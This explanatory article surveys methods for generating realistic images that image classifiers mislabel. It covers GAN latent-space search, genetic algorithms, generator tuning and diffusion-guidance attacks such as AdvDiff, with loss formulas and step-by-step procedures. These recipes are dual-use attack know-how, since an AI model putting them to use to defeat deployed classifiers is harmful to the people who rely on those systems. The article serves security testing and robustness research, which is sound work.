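# Generating realistic in-distribution images that classifiers get wrong, and what such errors show

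## What counts as a realistic, in-distribution error far from the training data

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "shark", "bicycle" or "fire engine". Almost all current classifiers are neural networks trained on large collections of labelled photographs, and good ones correctly label nearly every new photograph of the same sort. They also fail on some pictures that look ordinary and that any person could label at a glance. Since about 2018, researchers have developed ways to produce such pictures deliberately, mostly with generative models, which train on real images and make new ones. Security specialists use these pictures to learn what an attacker could get past a classifier, and software testers use them to find mistakes that a standard test set is too small to reveal.

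A classifier's error on a generated image is not always evidence against the classifier. The image may not show what the generator was meant to produce, or it may show something no camera would record. It may also be a near-copy of a training photograph, in which case the error is real but we learn little from it about new situations.

### Classifiers, test sets and true labels

Engineers who build a classifier split their labelled images in two. They fit the network to the training set, and they hold back the test set to measure how well the result works on images that played no part in the fitting. The usual assumption is that both sets are random draws from a single probability distribution $P$ over images and labels, the data distribution. For photographs from the web, $P$ is roughly whatever mix of scenes, cameras and habits produced the pictures that the collectors kept. Nobody can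 write it down. What one would like to know about a classifier $f$ is the probability of a wrong answer on a fresh draw,

$$\epsilon(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\,f(x) \neq y\,],$$

and the test error, the share of test images that $f$ gets wrong, is an estimate of it. The textbook chapter *Generalization in Classification* works out how good an estimate: with $n$ test images its standard deviation is at most $\sqrt{0.25/n}$, so about 10,000 images place the true rate within one percentage point with 95% confidence.

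A test set of 10,000 images measures accuracy precisely enough to compare classifiers, but it is nearly useless for finding rare mistakes. Suppose a classifier errs on one image in 100,000. About nine in ten such test sets would contain no image it gets wrong, yet a service that ran it on a billion photographs would make about 10,000 mistakes. A deliberate search can find mistakes that the test set misses, but by itself it doesn't show how often they occur.

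The $y$ in the formula is the true label, the class that people would give the image. The label recorded in a dataset is an attempt at the true label and can be wrong. ImageNet-1k is the standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, and researchers treat its validation set as a test set. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) relabelled that set and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, a third of the images fitted more than one class, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes.

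Mislabelled images are especially common among the images that classifiers seem to get wrong, because a correct answer always disagrees with a wrong label. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that 36% of the images in ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of such failures, are mislabelled, or 44% after correcting for the judges' own mistakes.

### How the question arose

Most earlier work on deliberately produced errors started from a photograph that the model classified correctly. An algorithm then altered the pixels slightly, often too little to see, until the classifier's answer changed, producing a perturbation-based adversarial example. This approach is convenient because the original label still applies if the change is small enough, so nobody needs to check what the altered picture shows.

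In July 2018, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that the field's rules for attackers matched no real threat. They counted well over fifty papers in which the attacker receives a random image and may add only a change of bounded size. They looked for a real product or service whose attacker would need the change to be undetectable, and found no compelling case. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, and spammers who put their text into pictures to get past filters compose the whole picture from scratch. Gilmer and colleagues proposed studying wider rules, including "non-suspicious" inputs, which may be anything that a person would take for real, and "content-constrained" inputs, which may be anything that shows the required content, such as a cat.

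Two months later, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest along these lines. Defenders would submit classifiers for a deliberately easy task, telling birds from bicycles. Attackers would get full access to the submitted code and could send in any picture. *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018), which announced the contest, mentioned photographs, 3D renderings, edited composites and the output of generative models. Because the pictures could come from anywhere, human judges had to label them. An attack would succeed only if every judge agreed that the picture was unambiguously a bird and the classifier confidently answered "bicycle", or vice versa. Ambiguous pictures, such as a bird riding a bicycle or an aerial view of a park, would not count. A classifier could abstain on an attacker's picture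 without penalty, but it had to answer correctly on at least 80% of a clean set, so it could not abstain on everything. The first defence to survive 90 days would win half the prize pool.

The full contest appears never to have opened. The organisers first ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks, two that perturbed pixels and one that rotated and shifted the image. According to the contest's code repository, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a classifier in December 2019 that scored 100% against all three on the 80% of images it was most confident about. In April 2020 the organisers wrote that they were checking this entry and preparing to launch the full contest. The code last changed in September 2020, and a user later asked, "Has this contest been abandoned ?", according to Ecosyste.ms. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*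 (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes a later, separate event. The warm-up used only restricted attacks, so the contest did not test the harder claim that some classifier could withstand arbitrary pictures of birds and bicycles.

### The formal definitions

Most later work builds on the definitions in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* by Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), who searched a generative model for images that a classifier gets wrong. Let $\mathcal{I}$ be the set of all digital images. The classifier $f$ gives one of $K$ labels to every image in $\mathcal{I}$, including pure static. An "oracle" $o$, which stands for human judgement, labels only the images in a subset $\mathcal{O} \subseteq \mathcal{I}$. These are the legitimate images, which Song and colleagues describe as those that look realistic to people.

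Now take a set $\mathcal{T}$ of test images, a small number $\epsilon$ (here a distance, not an error rate) and some way $\|\cdot\|$ of measuring the size of a pixel change. The perturbation-based adversarial examples are

$$\mathcal{A}_p = \{x \in \mathcal{O} \mid \exists\, x' \in \mathcal{T}:\ \|x - x'\| \le \epsilon \ \text{ and }\ f(x') = o(x') = o(x) \neq f(x)\}.$$

In words: some test image $x'$ lies within $\epsilon$ of $x$, people give both the same label, and the classifier gets $x'$ right and $x$ wrong. The unrestricted adversarial examples are

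$$\mathcal{A}_u = \{x \in \mathcal{O} \mid o(x) \neq f(x)\}.$$

$\mathcal{A}_p$ is a subset of $\mathcal{A}_u$. By definition, any $x$ in $\mathcal{A}_p$ is in $\mathcal{O}$ and satisfies $o(x) \neq f(x)$, which are the only conditions for membership in $\mathcal{A}_u$. The reverse is not true, because a misclassified picture with no test image near it belongs to $\mathcal{A}_u$ but not to $\mathcal{A}_p$.

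The definition of $\mathcal{A}_u$ does not require an attacker or a generator, so it also includes untouched photographs that the classifier gets wrong. Many papers call these natural adversarial examples. Usage varies between papers. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) places all such photographs in the perturbation-based set, because it counts a perturbation of size zero as small and does not require that the classifier got the starting image right. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) reserves "unrestricted" for altered versions of an existing image, which excludes images made from scratch.

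*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) writes $E$ for the error set, all the images that a classifier gets wrong, and $p$ for the distribution that the training images came from. Ordinary test error estimates $\Pr_{x \sim p}[x \in E]$, the amount of probability that falls in $E$. Work on perturbations estimates $\Pr_{x \sim p}[d(x, E) > \epsilon]$, the chance that a random image is more than $\epsilon$ from the nearest error. The two can differ greatly, because an error set that random noise seldom hits can still pass very close to an image. The paper calculates this for a linear classifier on small colour images of 3,072 numbers each. If the classifier errs on 1% of noisy copies of an image, and a typical noisy copy lies 5.54 units away, then there is an error only 0.23 units from the original. Searches for unrestricted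 examples try to find members of $E$ that a person would accept as legitimate, and they measure neither of these quantities.

### Four requirements that papers often merge

Papers on generated errors tend to report only the attack success rate, which is the share of generated images that the classifier gets wrong. They usually treat the class requested from the generator as the true class. A high rate can hide several separate failures.

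The classifier has to be wrong, obviously. The image also has to be valid, which Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, take to mean that a person can confidently give it a label from the classifier's own list of classes. It has to be in-distribution, that is, plausible as a draw from the data distribution. And, for the errors at issue here, it has to be far from every training image. None of these follows from the other three. Take a classifier of wildlife trained on photographs from the web, and consider four pictures:

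- A heron stands on the roof of a parked car. The training set holds nothing like it, and the classifier returns "heron". Here there is simply no error.
- A bird of prey hangs so high in the sky that people cannot tell a kite from an eagle. The photograph is real and resembles no training image, the recorded label is "kite", and the classifier returns "eagle". That is an error according to the record, but the image is not valid.
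- A shark has tartan skin, and the classifier returns "zebra". Everybody sees a shark, and no training image comes close, but no wildlife photographer will ever take this picture. It is out of distribution.
- A photographer took two frames of a swimming shark half a second apart. One is in the training set. The classifier returns "seal" for the other, which is valid and in-distribution and about as near to a training image as a picture can be.

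Collins and colleagues give an example that could meet all four requirements. A classifier that relies on ocean backgrounds to recognise sharks may mislabel a shark lying on sand. Such a picture is clear and ordinary, and it is far from the training photographs if they show sharks only in water.

The example also shows why the third requirement is hard to apply. Web photographs surely include some stranded sharks, so the picture is in-distribution for a web dataset but not for a dataset from underwater cameras. The same wrong answer can therefore count as a failure at the task the classifier was built for or at one it wasn't built for, depending on a distribution that is specified only by a finite sample.

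An image can be in-distribution and still unlike anything in the training set, because the training set is such a small sample. The textbook chapter *Generalization* notes that even the largest datasets are vanishingly small compared with the space of possible megapixel images. If photographs differed in only ten independent respects (animal, place, weather, angle and so on), with ten possibilities for each, there would be ten billion combinations, and a million training images could cover at most one in ten thousand. Most of the uncovered combinations would be plausible photographs.

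Pixel differences are a poor measure of how far an image is from the training data. Gilmer and colleagues note that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is a large change by the usual pixel measures, though people hardly notice it. Researchers therefore use semantic distance, the difference in what two images show. "Semantically distant" here always refers to the distance between an image and the training images, not between the true class and the predicted one. A shark on sand is just as far from the training photographs whether the classifier labels it "whale" or "fire engine".

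Some evidence suggests that the in-distribution requirement rules out most adversarial errors. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, built an artificial classification task whose correct answers they controlled. Without restrictions, they found adversarial errors almost everywhere, often blatant ones. When they allowed only images on the data manifold, the thin part of pixel space that the task's images occupy, 90% of the adversarial errors disappeared. The rest tended to lie near the true boundary between classes and to resemble ordinary hard test images. Their task was simple, and photographs may behave differently, but the result is a reason to be wary of any blatant error until someone has checked that the image belongs to the distribution.

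### Generative models and latent codes

A generative model turns random numbers into pictures. In many designs the input is a latent code of perhaps a hundred or a few hundred numbers, usually written $z$, and the set of all possible codes is the latent space. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels takes 196,608 numbers, so the code is too short to specify each pixel separately. Small changes to it tend to alter the content of the picture, such as an object's shape or pose. This makes latent codes attractive for finding errors. Riccio and Tonella observe that small pixel changes keep a search close to the images it started from, while a generative model can produce realistic images quite distant from anything in the dataset.

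A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator maps a random code to an image. The discriminator scores how real an image looks, given a mixture of real and generated images. Training adjusts the discriminator to separate the two groups and the generator to raise the scores of its own images. If training succeeds, the generator produces images that the discriminator can't distinguish from real ones. The generator never copies a training image directly, because its only information about the real data comes from the discriminator's scores.

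A variational autoencoder also pairs two networks, but trains them toward the same objective. The encoder compresses an image into the means and variances of a normal distribution over latent codes, and the decoder turns a code drawn from that distribution back into an image. Training reduces the difference between the original and its reconstruction while keeping the distributions of codes close to a standard normal distribution. This second condition makes the model generative, because the decoder can then turn a code drawn from the standard normal into a plausible new image without starting from an existing one.

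A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. Training mixes random noise $\epsilon$ (a third meaning of the letter) into a real image $x_0$ to get $x_t = \alpha(t)\,x_0 + \beta(t)\,\epsilon$, where a larger $t$ means more noise, until almost nothing of the image is left. A network learns to predict the noise, and hence the original, from the noisy version. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and applies the network many times, removing a little noise at each step. The predicted noise, divided by $-\beta(t)$, estimates the direction in pixel space in which the noisy image becomes more probable, so each step moves the image towards the region where real images lie. The starting noise serves as the latent code, though in the basic version it has as many numbers as the image. Many current systems run this process on the compressed codes of an autoencoder instead.

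All three kinds of model can take a requested class $y$ as an extra input, which gives a generator $g(z, y)$. The requested class then stands in for the label a dataset would supply. A new image has no recorded label, so somebody has to decide what the right one is, which Riccio and Tonella call the oracle problem. If the generator were perfect, people would always agree with the request, $o(g(z,y)) = y$, and every code with $f(g(z,y)) \neq y$ would yield an unrestricted adversarial example. Real generators sometimes produce the wrong animal or only part of the right one. A search for codes where $f$ disagrees with $y$ tends to find these images, for the same reason that wrong labels collect in ImageNet-Hard, so its results mix the classifier's errors with the generator's.

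## Searching the latent space of a generative model

The simplest way to find errors with a generator is to draw random codes and keep the images that the classifier labels differently from the requested class. A good classifier gives nearly every image the requested label, and many of the exceptions are the generator's mistakes. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) tried this on handwritten digits as a baseline in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*. People saw the requested digit in only 66% of the images that the classifier labeled differently. Most methods therefore search for codes that produce classifier errors.

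### Gradient search from a random code

The attack by Song and colleagues starts with an auxiliary classifier GAN, which trains a classifier $c$ alongside the generator $g(z,y)$ and the discriminator. The classifier learns to predict the class of both real and generated images. Training rewards the generator for producing images that $c$ assigns to the requested class $y$.

After training, all the networks stay fixed and only the code changes. The attacker picks a class $s$ that the image should show and a wrong class $t$ that the classifier under test should answer. The attacker then draws a starting code $z^0$ of $m$ numbers from a standard normal distribution, sets $z = z^0$, and moves $z$ by gradient descent to reduce the sum

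$$\mathcal{L}_0 + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_1 + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_2.$$

The coefficients $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ scale the second and third terms. The gradient runs back through the classifier and then the generator, so the attacker needs the weights of both.

The first term makes the classifier err. With $f(t \mid x)$ for the classifier's confidence that $x$ belongs to class $t$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_0 = -\log f(t \mid g(z,s)).$$

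At a confidence of 0.01 the term is about 4.6, and at 0.9 it is about 0.1. It is the only term that pushes the image towards an error. An attacker who will accept any wrong answer replaces $t$ with the wrong class that currently has the highest confidence.

The second term keeps the code near its starting point:

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\{|z_i - z_i^0| - r,\ 0\}.$$

Each number in the code can move by up to $r$ without penalty, and only the distance beyond $r$ is penalized. With $r = 0.1$, a number that has moved by 0.5 adds $0.4/m$ to the penalty. Song and colleagues warn that without this term, every run for a given class might converge on the same image. Each run starts from a different random code, so staying near the start keeps the results varied.

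The third term asks the auxiliary classifier to go on recognising the intended class:

$$\mathcal{L}_2 = -\log c(s \mid g(z,s)).$$

Without the term that uses $c$, the search could satisfy $\mathcal{L}_0$ by turning a requested 3 into a real 8, which $f$ would then label correctly. The term helps only if $c$ and $f$ make different mistakes, and Song and colleagues hypothesize that they do. It also steers the search away from real errors that both networks make, such as mistaking an odd-looking 3 for an 8.

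After 100 to 500 steps, the program checks whether the classifier now predicts $t$. If not, the program draws a new $z^0$ and starts again.

### Adding noise to the generated image

In a second version of the attack, the search may also adjust the pixels directly. It replaces $g(z,y)$ with

$$g(z,y) + \eta \tanh(\tau),$$

where $\tau$ holds one adjustable number per pixel. Since $\tanh$ always lies between −1 and 1, no pixel moves by more than $\eta$. The search then changes $z$ and $\tau$ together.

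Song and colleagues point out that ordinary perturbation attacks are a special case of their method. In this case, the generator is a lookup table that returns stored test images, $\lambda_1$ is so large that the search can't leave the image it started from, and $\lambda_2$ is zero, so only the bounded pixel noise is left to optimise. Because the noisy version of the method includes such attacks, when it fools a classifier, one can't tell whether the shape of the digit or the noise was responsible. This matters for anyone who wants to learn what sort of digit the classifier fails on.

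The noise had little consistent effect on the success rate against the classifier under test, but it made the images more likely to fool other classifiers. Song and colleagues tested five other classifiers on images that had fooled one network but that people had labelled as intended. Without noise, these classifiers labelled 77% to 95% of the images correctly, compared with 96% to 99.5% of ordinary digits. With noise, they labelled 63% to 85% correctly. Even a network of the same design, trained differently, got 95% of the noise-free images right. This means most of the noise-free errors were specific to one trained network and did not come from digits that are hard to classify in general.

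### The test against certified classifiers

Song and colleagues ran their best-known test on MNIST, a set of 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits. They attacked two classifiers that had certificates, one by Raghunathan and colleagues and one by Kolter and Wong. A certificate is a mathematical proof that the classifier will still label a particular image correctly if no pixel changes by more than a stated amount. For changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, the certificates guaranteed that attacks could succeed on at most 35.0% of images for the first classifier and 5.8% for the second.

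Song and colleagues generated 1,000 images of each digit for each classifier, without added noise, and counted any misclassification as a success. Five crowd workers labelled every image, with "N/A" as an option, and the majority vote was taken as the true label. On ordinary MNIST digits, the majority vote matched the recorded label 99.6% of the time. Workers saw the requested digit in 86.6% of the images made against the first classifier and 88.8% of those made against the second.

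Those percentages are not directly comparable with 35.0% and 5.8%, which are caps on the share of existing digits that an attacker could alter successfully. The search abandons any starting code that doesn't lead to an error, so all 10,000 images fool the classifier. People labelled 86.6% of them as the requested digit. That figure doesn't measure how many starting codes led to an error, or how often the classifier would fail on digits that people actually write.

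The certificates also remain true, because they cover only images within 0.1 of a certified digit at every pixel, and the generated digits are new drawings. If people see a 3 and the classifier answers 8, the proofs imply that the image differs from every certified 3 by more than 0.1 in at least one pixel. The experiment shows that the certificates cover only a small part of the space of plausible digits.

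Results for the digit 1 were much worse. Workers saw a 1 in only 48.3% of the images meant to be 1s for the first classifier and 57.3% for the second, while every other digit scored above 80%. The 1s account for nearly two-fifths of the images that failed the human check. Song and colleagues don't explain this, but a plausible reason is that a 1 is a single stroke, so the search has few ways to change it without producing another digit or no digit at all. The third term of the loss might have prevented some of these failures, but Song and colleagues set $\lambda_2$ to zero in all their MNIST runs, so only the generator and the limit on movement kept the images in their class.

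The same paper argues theoretically that when the classifier disagrees with the requested class, the classifier is more likely to be at fault, but for the digit 1 it was at fault only about half the time. Song and colleagues prove a bound on how much a random linear map's outputs change, on average, when its inputs move slightly. The bound is lower for maps with few inputs and many outputs. A generator has this shape because it turns a short code into many pixels, while a classifier has the opposite shape. A small step in the code should therefore change the classifier's answer before it changes what the picture shows. The proof requires the map's weights to be independent of one another, and Song and colleagues extend it to real networks without proof, under assumptions they call strong. The independence assumption fits a trained generator poorly because neighbouring pixels move together.

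Song and colleagues trained the GAN on all of MNIST, including the test images, but trained the classifiers only on the training set. They assumed that an attacker could collect plenty of images. The extra images probably did little to raise the success rate, since both classifiers label more than 95% of the test digits correctly. But because the GAN had seen the 10,000 test digits, they can't be used to check independently whether its output is new.

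The generated images looked more natural than images made by perturbing pixels. Song and colleagues strengthened an ordinary pixel attack until it fooled the first certified classifier about as often as the generated images did, which took changes of up to 0.31 per pixel. They then showed people an adversarial digit beside a real one and asked which was synthetic. People picked out the perturbed digit 92.9% of the time and the generated one 76.8% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

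### Starting from a real image

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, had already searched a GAN's latent space, but from a different starting point. They wanted the smallest natural change to a given image that would alter the classifier's answer. For this they trained an extra network, the inverter $I$, which maps an image $x$ to a code from which the generator $G$ can roughly rebuild it. They then looked for

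$$z^* = \arg\min_{z}\ \|z - I(x)\| \quad \text{such that} \quad f(G(z)) \neq f(x),$$

that is, the nearest code whose image gets a different answer.

The search draws 5,000 random codes very close to $I(x)$, renders them as images and runs the classifier on them. If none of the images changes the classifier's prediction, the search widens the radius by 0.01 and tries again. Once some do, it keeps the code nearest to $I(x)$. A faster version starts with a wide radius and narrows it. Both versions need only the classifier's predictions, so they also work on models without gradients, such as random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees.

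The distance $\|z^* - I(x)\|$ measures the classifier's robustness. Over 100 test digits, it averaged 1.24 for a random forest with 90.5% accuracy and 1.61 for a neural network with 98.7%, and it rose with accuracy across 80 further classifiers. In a small pilot study, people thought 88% of the digits made to fool the forest looked handwritten, but only 71% of those made to fool the network. When the classifier is more accurate, the search has to go further and more often leaves the region where the generator produces realistic images.

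Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a small step in latent space leaves the class unchanged. The formula requires only that the classifier's answer change, and sometimes the new answer is correct. In their experiment with photographs of churches and towers, the changes that switched the answer from "church" to "tower" included narrowing the building and turning a tree into a tower, which might well change a person's answer too. And since each result is the nearest one to an existing image, the method isn't suited to finding errors far from known data.

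### Changing the generator

In both of these methods the generator stays as it was, and each new error needs a new search. Dunn and colleagues changed the generator's weights in 2019 so that it would produce errors directly. They added a second term to the usual GAN loss:

$$\ell = f(x)_y - \max_{c \neq y} f(x)_c,$$

the classifier's score for the requested class minus its highest score for any other. A negative value means an error.

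Simply adding the two loss terms failed. Dunn and colleagues measured the angle between their gradients during training and found that they came to point in nearly opposite directions, so each step towards an error made the images less realistic. They made three changes. First, they trained the GAN normally before introducing the new term. Second, they passed both losses through a function that flattens out once a loss is good enough, so there was little to gain from making the classifier more confident in a wrong answer. Third, they used the new term at each step only with a certain probability, and otherwise trained for realism alone. Without this last change, nearly every image fooled the classifier, but the images were noticeably unrealistic.

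Against Kolter and Wong's certified classifier, people agreed with the requested digit on 80% of the errors, up from 66% for the untuned GAN. Part of that increase is probably because an untuned GAN rarely fools the classifier, so its occasional malformed digits make up a large share of the apparent errors. Dunn and colleagues also found that their digits lay much further from the training images than perturbation attacks usually reach. Once trained, the generator needs a single pass per image, which they report is 400 to 2,000 times faster than the search by Song and colleagues.

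They then tuned BigGAN, a large generator trained on ImageNet, and within 40 training steps more than 99% of its images fooled the classifier. They collected no human labels for these images, so the figure is correct only if every image still showed the requested class. That is doubtful, because the Inception Score, an automatic measure of image quality, typically fell from 70 to 12 during tuning on ImageNet.

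A year later, in *Investigating Distributional Robustness*, Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020) altered BigGAN's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next, instead of its weights. Their method adds a small adjustment to the activations at every layer, using gradients to find adjustments that make the classifier give a chosen wrong answer. It starts with a tight limit on the total size of the adjustments and loosens it until the answer changes. Early layers control things like shape and layout, and later ones control texture and fine detail, so restricting the adjustments to some layers tests one sort of change at a time.

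A single labeller, who didn't know the purpose of the study, checked the pictures, and Dunn and colleagues dropped any that no longer showed the original class. They compared ResNet50, a standard ImageNet classifier, with versions trained to resist pixel changes. When they adjusted only the generator's last six layers, fooling ResNet50 took an average change of 7.4, and fooling one of the resistant versions took 141. When they adjusted only the first six, it took 89 for ResNet50 and 33 for the resistant version. Dunn and colleagues suggest that training against pixel changes makes a classifier rely more on shape and layout, including unreliable cues in them. The resistant version was also much less accurate on unaltered images, at 58% against 76%, which may explain part of the gap.

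Adjusting activations can also take the generator outside what it learned, because there may be no latent code that produces those activations. Some results are also hard to score. One picture of a mountain tent was classified as a "Norwich terrier" after the method flattened the mountains and added what Dunn and colleagues call a "suspiciously dog-shaped rock formation".

### Search by genetic algorithm

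Software testers often can't get a classifier's gradients, or don't want a method that depends on them. Many use a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of codes, selects the best and recombines them. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, describe a typical version. It scores each image $x$ by its fitness,

$$\text{fitness}(x) = \sigma_{\text{expected}}(x) - \max_{i \neq \text{expected}} \sigma_i(x),$$

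where $\sigma_i(x)$ is the classifier's confidence in class $i$. This is the difference that Dunn and colleagues used as a training loss in 2019. Low values are good, and a negative value means that the classifier gives the wrong label. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Generate an image from a starting code, and discard the code if the classifier already gets the image wrong.
2. Make 25 variants of the code by adding random noise to each.
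3. Generate all 25 images and compute their fitness. If any value is negative, return the image with the lowest and stop.
4. If the best fitness is the same as last time, double the size of the noise. Otherwise reset it.
5. Keep the ten best codes and fill the other 15 places with offspring. Each takes the first part of its code from one parent and the rest from another, plus fresh noise. Any number outside the range seen when the generator was trained is pulled back into it.
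6. Return to step 3, up to 250 times.

Suppose the expected class is 5 and codes have only four numbers. The starting image gets confidences of 0.80 for 5 and 0.12 for 6, so its fitness is 0.68. After a few rounds, the search has found two good codes. The first, $(0.4, -1.1, 0.7, 0.2)$, gets confidences of 0.55 and 0.35, for a fitness of 0.20. The second, $(0.1, -0.9, 1.3, -0.5)$, gets 0.58 and 0.33, for a fitness of 0.25. Joining the first half of the first code to the second half of the second gives $(0.4, -1.1, 1.3, -0.5)$, which noise then changes to $(0.45, -1.20, 1.32, -0.38)$. If the new image gets confidences of 0.41 for 5 and 0.52 for 6, its fitness is −0.11 and the search stops.

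The fitness calculation doesn't check whether the final image still shows a 5, so the result would be just as negative if the search had gradually redrawn the 5 as a 6. Stopping at the first negative value makes this worse, because it returns images on which the classifier only just changes its answer, and people may find many of those ambiguous too. The first step also discards images that the classifier gets wrong without any search, some of which may be real errors.

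More recently, *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) applies the same kind of search loop to the latent codes of a conditional GAN.

### What later generators changed

The experiments of 2017 to 2020 are now mainly of historical interest, because most relied on GANs that could draw digits and small pictures. Maryam and colleagues tested what better models add by running the same genetic algorithm on three kinds of generator. Of 100 starting images of teddy bears from each generator, the classifier recognised 14 from a variational autoencoder, 85 from BigGAN and 87 from the diffusion model Stable Diffusion. With the larger of two noise settings, the search then turned at least 97% of the usable starting codes into apparent errors for every generator and dataset, so the attack success rate hardly distinguishes a good generator from a poor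 one. The generators differed more in how many of their images people accepted, and diffusion did best on the more complex datasets.

Diffusion is also slow. Maryam and colleagues measured about 0.02 seconds per ImageNet image for BigGAN and 1.9 seconds for Stable Diffusion. A search that uses all 250 rounds generates 6,250 images, which would take about two minutes with BigGAN and more than three hours with Stable Diffusion.

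GANs became easier to control with StyleGAN, introduced in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018). StyleGAN converts the random code $z$ into an intermediate code $w$, which feeds into every layer of the generator. Using one $w$ for the early layers and another for the later ones can combine the shape of one image with the colours of another. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) uses this control to change one chosen attribute, for example to look for faces with glasses that a glasses detector misses.

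*Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) blends the intermediate codes of two images, with a separate weight for each layer. One image shows the starting class and the other shows the class that the classifier ranks second. The paper compares this method with SINVAD, an earlier genetic search over the codes of a variational autoencoder. On ten ImageNet classes, the starting class fell out of the classifier's top two for 59% of SINVAD's final images, against 7% with blending. Blending stays closer to the starting class, but it aims for images on which the two classes score equally and reaches them by mixing in features of the second class, so the resulting image may really be halfway between, say, a hen and an ostrich.

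StyleGAN users can also pull codes towards the average code $\bar w$, a step known as truncation:

$$w' = \bar w + \psi\,(w - \bar w), \qquad 0 < \psi \le 1.$$

A smaller $\psi$ gives more typical and usually more realistic images, with less variety. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) measured the effect on searches for errors. On MNIST, human reviewers accepted 11 of 25 images without truncation and 20 of 25 at $\psi = 0.6$, while the average perceptual difference between accepted images fell by about a fifth. The samples are small, but the trade-off is a problem for anyone looking for errors far from the training data, because truncation makes images more realistic by making them less unusual.

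*Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) introduces LATTE, which moves an existing image's latent code towards "anchor" codes from other classes. Across five datasets and ten classifiers, LATTE exposed more faults than earlier latent-space methods, but many of its images remained close in content to the originals.

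## Steering a diffusion model towards images the classifier gets wrong

A GAN turns a latent code into an image in one pass, so a search for misclassified images can only try another code or alter the network. A diffusion model builds an image over dozens or hundreds of denoising steps, and a program can adjust the image slightly at each one. Since 2023, several methods have used these adjustments to produce images that a classifier gets wrong. They adapt a technique already used to make diffusion models generate images of a requested class.

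### Class guidance

Write $\hat\epsilon(x_t)$ for the noise that the network predicts in an image $x_t$ at noise level $t$. The direction that each denoising step follows, called the score, is then

$$\nabla \log p(x_t) = -\frac{\hat\epsilon(x_t)}{\beta(t)}.$$

To draw class $y$, the sampler needs the same direction for images of that class only. By Bayes' theorem,

$$\nabla \log p(x_t \mid y) = \nabla \log p(x_t) + \nabla \log p(y \mid x_t).$$

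The last term points towards images that look more like $y$. Classifier guidance gets it from the gradient of a separate classifier trained on noisy images. Most current systems use classifier-free guidance instead, in which one network learns to predict noise both with and without the class label. The difference between its two predictions, $v_y = \hat\epsilon(x_t, y) - \hat\epsilon(x_t)$, supplies the missing direction, and a weight $\omega$ sets how hard to push:

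$$-\frac{1}{\beta(t)}\left[\hat\epsilon(x_t) + \omega v_y\right].$$

With $\omega = 0$ the sampler ignores the class, and with $\omega = 1$ it follows the equation from Bayes' theorem. Larger values produce images that match the class more strongly but vary less. Collins and colleagues used 7.5 for NatADiff. They point out that images guided with such weights don't faithfully sample the distribution the model learned, even without an attack.

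### Adversarial guidance

Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, added a second push, towards a wrong class $\tilde y$ chosen in advance. In the notation above, the combined direction is

$$-\frac{1}{\beta(t)}\left[\hat\epsilon(x_t) + \omega v_y\right] + s\,\nabla_{x_t} \log f(\tilde y \mid x_t),$$

where $f(\tilde y \mid x_t)$ is the confidence of the classifier under test in the wrong class. (In the GAN attack, $s$ and $t$ stood for classes. Here $s$ is the strength of the push and $t$ is the noise level.) The bracket keeps the picture realistic and in class $y$, and the last term makes the classifier err.

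The formula treats the true class and the classifier's answer as independent given the noisy image. The sampler therefore moves towards pictures that score well for both the true class $y$ and the classifier's answer $\tilde y$. These can include unusual members of $y$ that the classifier mistakes for $\tilde y$, but also pictures containing both classes and ordinary pictures of $y$ with a faint pixel pattern that switches the classifier's answer.

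Dai and colleagues derive the size of the push from the sampling process. Each denoising step draws the next image from a normal distribution with some mean $m$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$. Bayes' theorem multiplies this distribution by $f(\tilde y \mid x)$. If $\log f$ is roughly a straight line near $m$, with slope $g$, the product is

$$e^{-\|x-m\|^2/2\sigma_t^2}\; e^{\,g\cdot(x-m)} \;\propto\; e^{-\|x-m-\sigma_t^2 g\|^2/2\sigma_t^2},$$

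which is the same normal distribution with its mean moved by $\sigma_t^2 g$. So the attack takes an ordinary step to $x_{t-1}$ and then adds $s\,\sigma_t^2\,\nabla \log f(\tilde y \mid x_{t-1})$.

A second mechanism changes the starting noise. After generating an image, the program computes the gradient of $\log f$ at that image, scales it by a strength $a$, adds it to the starting noise and generates again, for $N$ rounds in all. On ImageNet, Dai and colleagues used $s = 0.7$, $a = 0.5$ and $N = 5$. Raising $s$ or $a$ produces more errors, but at $s = 10$ the images had noisy textures and at $a = 10$ they were noisy all over. More rounds help fool an accurate classifier but lower the image quality, because the starting noise drifts from the purely random noise normally used.

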